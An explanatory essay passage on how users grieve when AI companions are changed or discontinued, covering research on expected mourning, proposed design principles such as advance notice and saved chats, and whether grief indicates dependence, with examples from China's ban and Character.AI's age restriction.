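Being able to return to the earlier version reduced expected mourning after a bad update, but on Reddit the hope of returning seemed to prolong distress. Both could be true, since a button that restores the old companion ends most of the loss, while people who hope the right prompt might restore it keep grieving. The option to go back also increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Restoration may also be temporary, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o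 and its users lost it again six months later.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people can feel a loss even when their companion improves. Participants who imagined that their companion had become capable of talking to 8,000 other users and being deeply in love with 600 of them agreed that it was more capable. However, their expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 among people who imagined no change.

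Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for companies:

- Give users a clear ending, and tell them what is changing and whether it is permanent.
- Acknowledge the loss, but help users turn to new activities and relationships.
- Mark roleplay clearly as fiction and use it to practise social skills.
- Help users apply what they have learned with friends and family.

One of the paper's designs is a companion in the form of a cloud, whose life cycle the user knows about from the start. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists more practical recommendations from the paper, including advance notice of changes, a gradual "sunset mode" and chat records that users can save and read.

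Advance notice and saved chats cost little and would help people who only want a record, however attached they are. The cloud is riskier because companies would have to build in an ending that many customers don't want, and children still grieved when their Tamagotchis died, even though the toys were designed to have short lives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer their designs as prototypes for discussion, so we don't yet know whether the designs would make grief shorter or milder.

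### Whether grief shows dependence

Grief after a loss is good evidence of attachment but poor evidence of dependence. If a woman cries for a month after her dog dies, that shows she loved it, but not that she lost sleep, work or friends because of the dog while it was alive. The same goes for a man who grieves for his Replika. Both would score as more dependent while grieving on questionnaires that count distress at separation towards "emotional dependence".

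People can also be dependent without grieving. A smoker whose brand disappears buys another, because he needs nicotine rather than that particular cigarette. Whether someone accepts a substitute may therefore help distinguish craving from grief. A user who loses her companion but is content after an hour with a rival app probably missed the activity, while a user who accepts no other chatbot is more likely to be mourning a particular companion. The test is imperfect, since a widower who remarries quickly may still have loved his first wife.

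The man who deleted his knight felt empty afterwards, which is grief. He may also have been dependent on the story before he quit, since he was spending more and more time in it and thinking about it constantly. But he managed to stop, and we don't know whether he went back.

Regulators face this problem when they ban companions to prevent dependence. In July 2026, a Chinese policy banning AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect, and Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void". After Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, some described the change as "absolute hell". Supporters of a ban can take such distress as proof that users were dependent, and opponents can take it as proof that the ban is cruel, but attached users would be distressed whichever side was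 right.

Grief is evidence against reading the pet research to mean that a strong bond is harmless as long as it doesn't replace people. Prolonged grief by definition disrupts daily life, and it can follow a healthy relationship. Dog owners accept this risk in exchange for years of companionship. Chatbot users face it too, but a company can discontinue a chatbot at any time, so all its users may suffer the loss at once.

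How people are doing some months after a loss would be better evidence about dependence than the grief itself. Researchers could study this by comparing people who were just under 18 when Character.AI's ban took effect with people who had just turned 18 and kept their access. The two groups should otherwise be very similar. If the younger group were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends than the older group six months later, the companion had probably been doing them some harm, however much they missed it.
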